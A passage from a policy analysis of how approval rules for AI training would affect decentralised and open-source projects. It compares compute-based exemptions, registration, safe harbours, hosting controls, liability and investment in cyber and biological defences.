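The cost of applying would burden small projects most, because much of it doesn't depend on the size of the run. Suppose an application costs $2 million in tests, security work and legal advice. At the computing prices used earlier, that is 0.4% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, but 80% of the cost of a run the size of Covenant-72B's. Out of Control predicts that large companies will cope with such costs while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers drop out. An approval rule could therefore increase the concentration of power that decentralised training is meant to reduce.

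Such a rule could also disadvantage countries without large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research on a "Compute South", whose countries have less influence over how AI develops, and a "Compute Desert", whose countries have almost none. If the countries that own most of the chips wrote the rule, it would bind people in the others without giving them a say. It could also prevent them from training models jointly, which is one of the few ways they might gain influence.

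### Exemptions, registration and a safe harbour

A size exemption would remove most of this burden if it applied to the total compute behind a model. Every decentralised run with a known compute total has used less than 10^24 operations, so exempting models below 10^25 would spare them all and reduce safety little while better models are free to download. The exemption shouldn't cover training on restricted biological data. It also shouldn't depend on the size of the organisation or of each contribution, because organisers could then get a large run exempted by splitting it into small parts or using a small foundation as its coordinator.

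A light registration duty would be enough for training runs between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The organiser would give a name, the planned compute, the kind of data and a list of who will receive the weights, and could start training the same day. If the largest decentralised runs kept growing at the 20-fold annual rate Epoch AI found, they would cross that range in about nine months. The register would therefore give the regulator a little warning before a network needed approval.

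Consortia above the threshold could get a safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to penalise anyone who meets certain conditions. The members would accept audits, keep a record of every copy of the weights and name a coordinator able to stop the run. In return, the regulator would decide within a fixed time, and no member would pay for a breach it neither caused nor knew about. This would remove the reason for careful members to leave. In the earlier example of ten members, that reason was an expected bill of $7,200 each for other people's accidents. The conditions should be open to any group that can meet them, unlike New York's exemption, which covers only one named consortium.

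A safe harbour would do little for an open network without a coordinator. Its volunteers could get a smaller protection that covers anyone who checked the public register before joining and left when the approval lapsed.

### Alternatives to approval

Other measures could replace an approval rule or make up for its gaps.

| Measure | When it works | Effect on an open network | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
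| Approval before training | Before the model exists | Reaches organisers and large contributors | Delay and paperwork |
| Controls on hosting and use | After release | Reaches hosting companies, but not home users | Monitoring of customers |
| Liability | After someone suffers harm | Reaches only people with names and money | Insurance and lawsuits |
| Investment in defences | At any time | Works whoever trained the model | Public money |

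Controls on hosting deserve more attention than they usually get. Kryś and colleagues point out that even after a model's weights are released, running it on a large scale still takes specialised chips, which are usually in data centres. A government could require hosting companies to refuse a dangerous model or cut off abusive customers. This could limit large-scale cyberattacks, but it wouldn't stop one person from asking a model on a home computer about pathogens. Some startups are also trying to run large models across networks of many small machines, which would make these controls less effective if it worked.

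The United States has so far left this gap open. Its unpublished framework for frontier models says it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An official quoted in the article treats the use of Chinese models as a separate dispute about access and government purchasing.

Liability avoids the delay of an approval process and gives a company or a named consortium a reason to be careful, particularly if it has to buy insurance. It is a poor remedy for a catastrophe whose damages no one could pay, and it has little effect on anonymous contributors.

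Better defences help even when nobody can find the people who trained a model or are running it. After Mythos showed exceptional hacking skill, Anthropic held back its general release, and companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined an effort to fix the weaknesses it had found in important software. If downloadable models are six to 12 months behind, defenders have roughly that long to fix such weaknesses, and a slower decentralised project gives them longer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can include this benefit by treating waiting as a way to reduce the danger as well as reveal it. Improving defences in this way suits software, which companies can update in days. Vaccines and protection against new pathogens take much longer, so the case for requiring approval in advance is stronger for biological risks.
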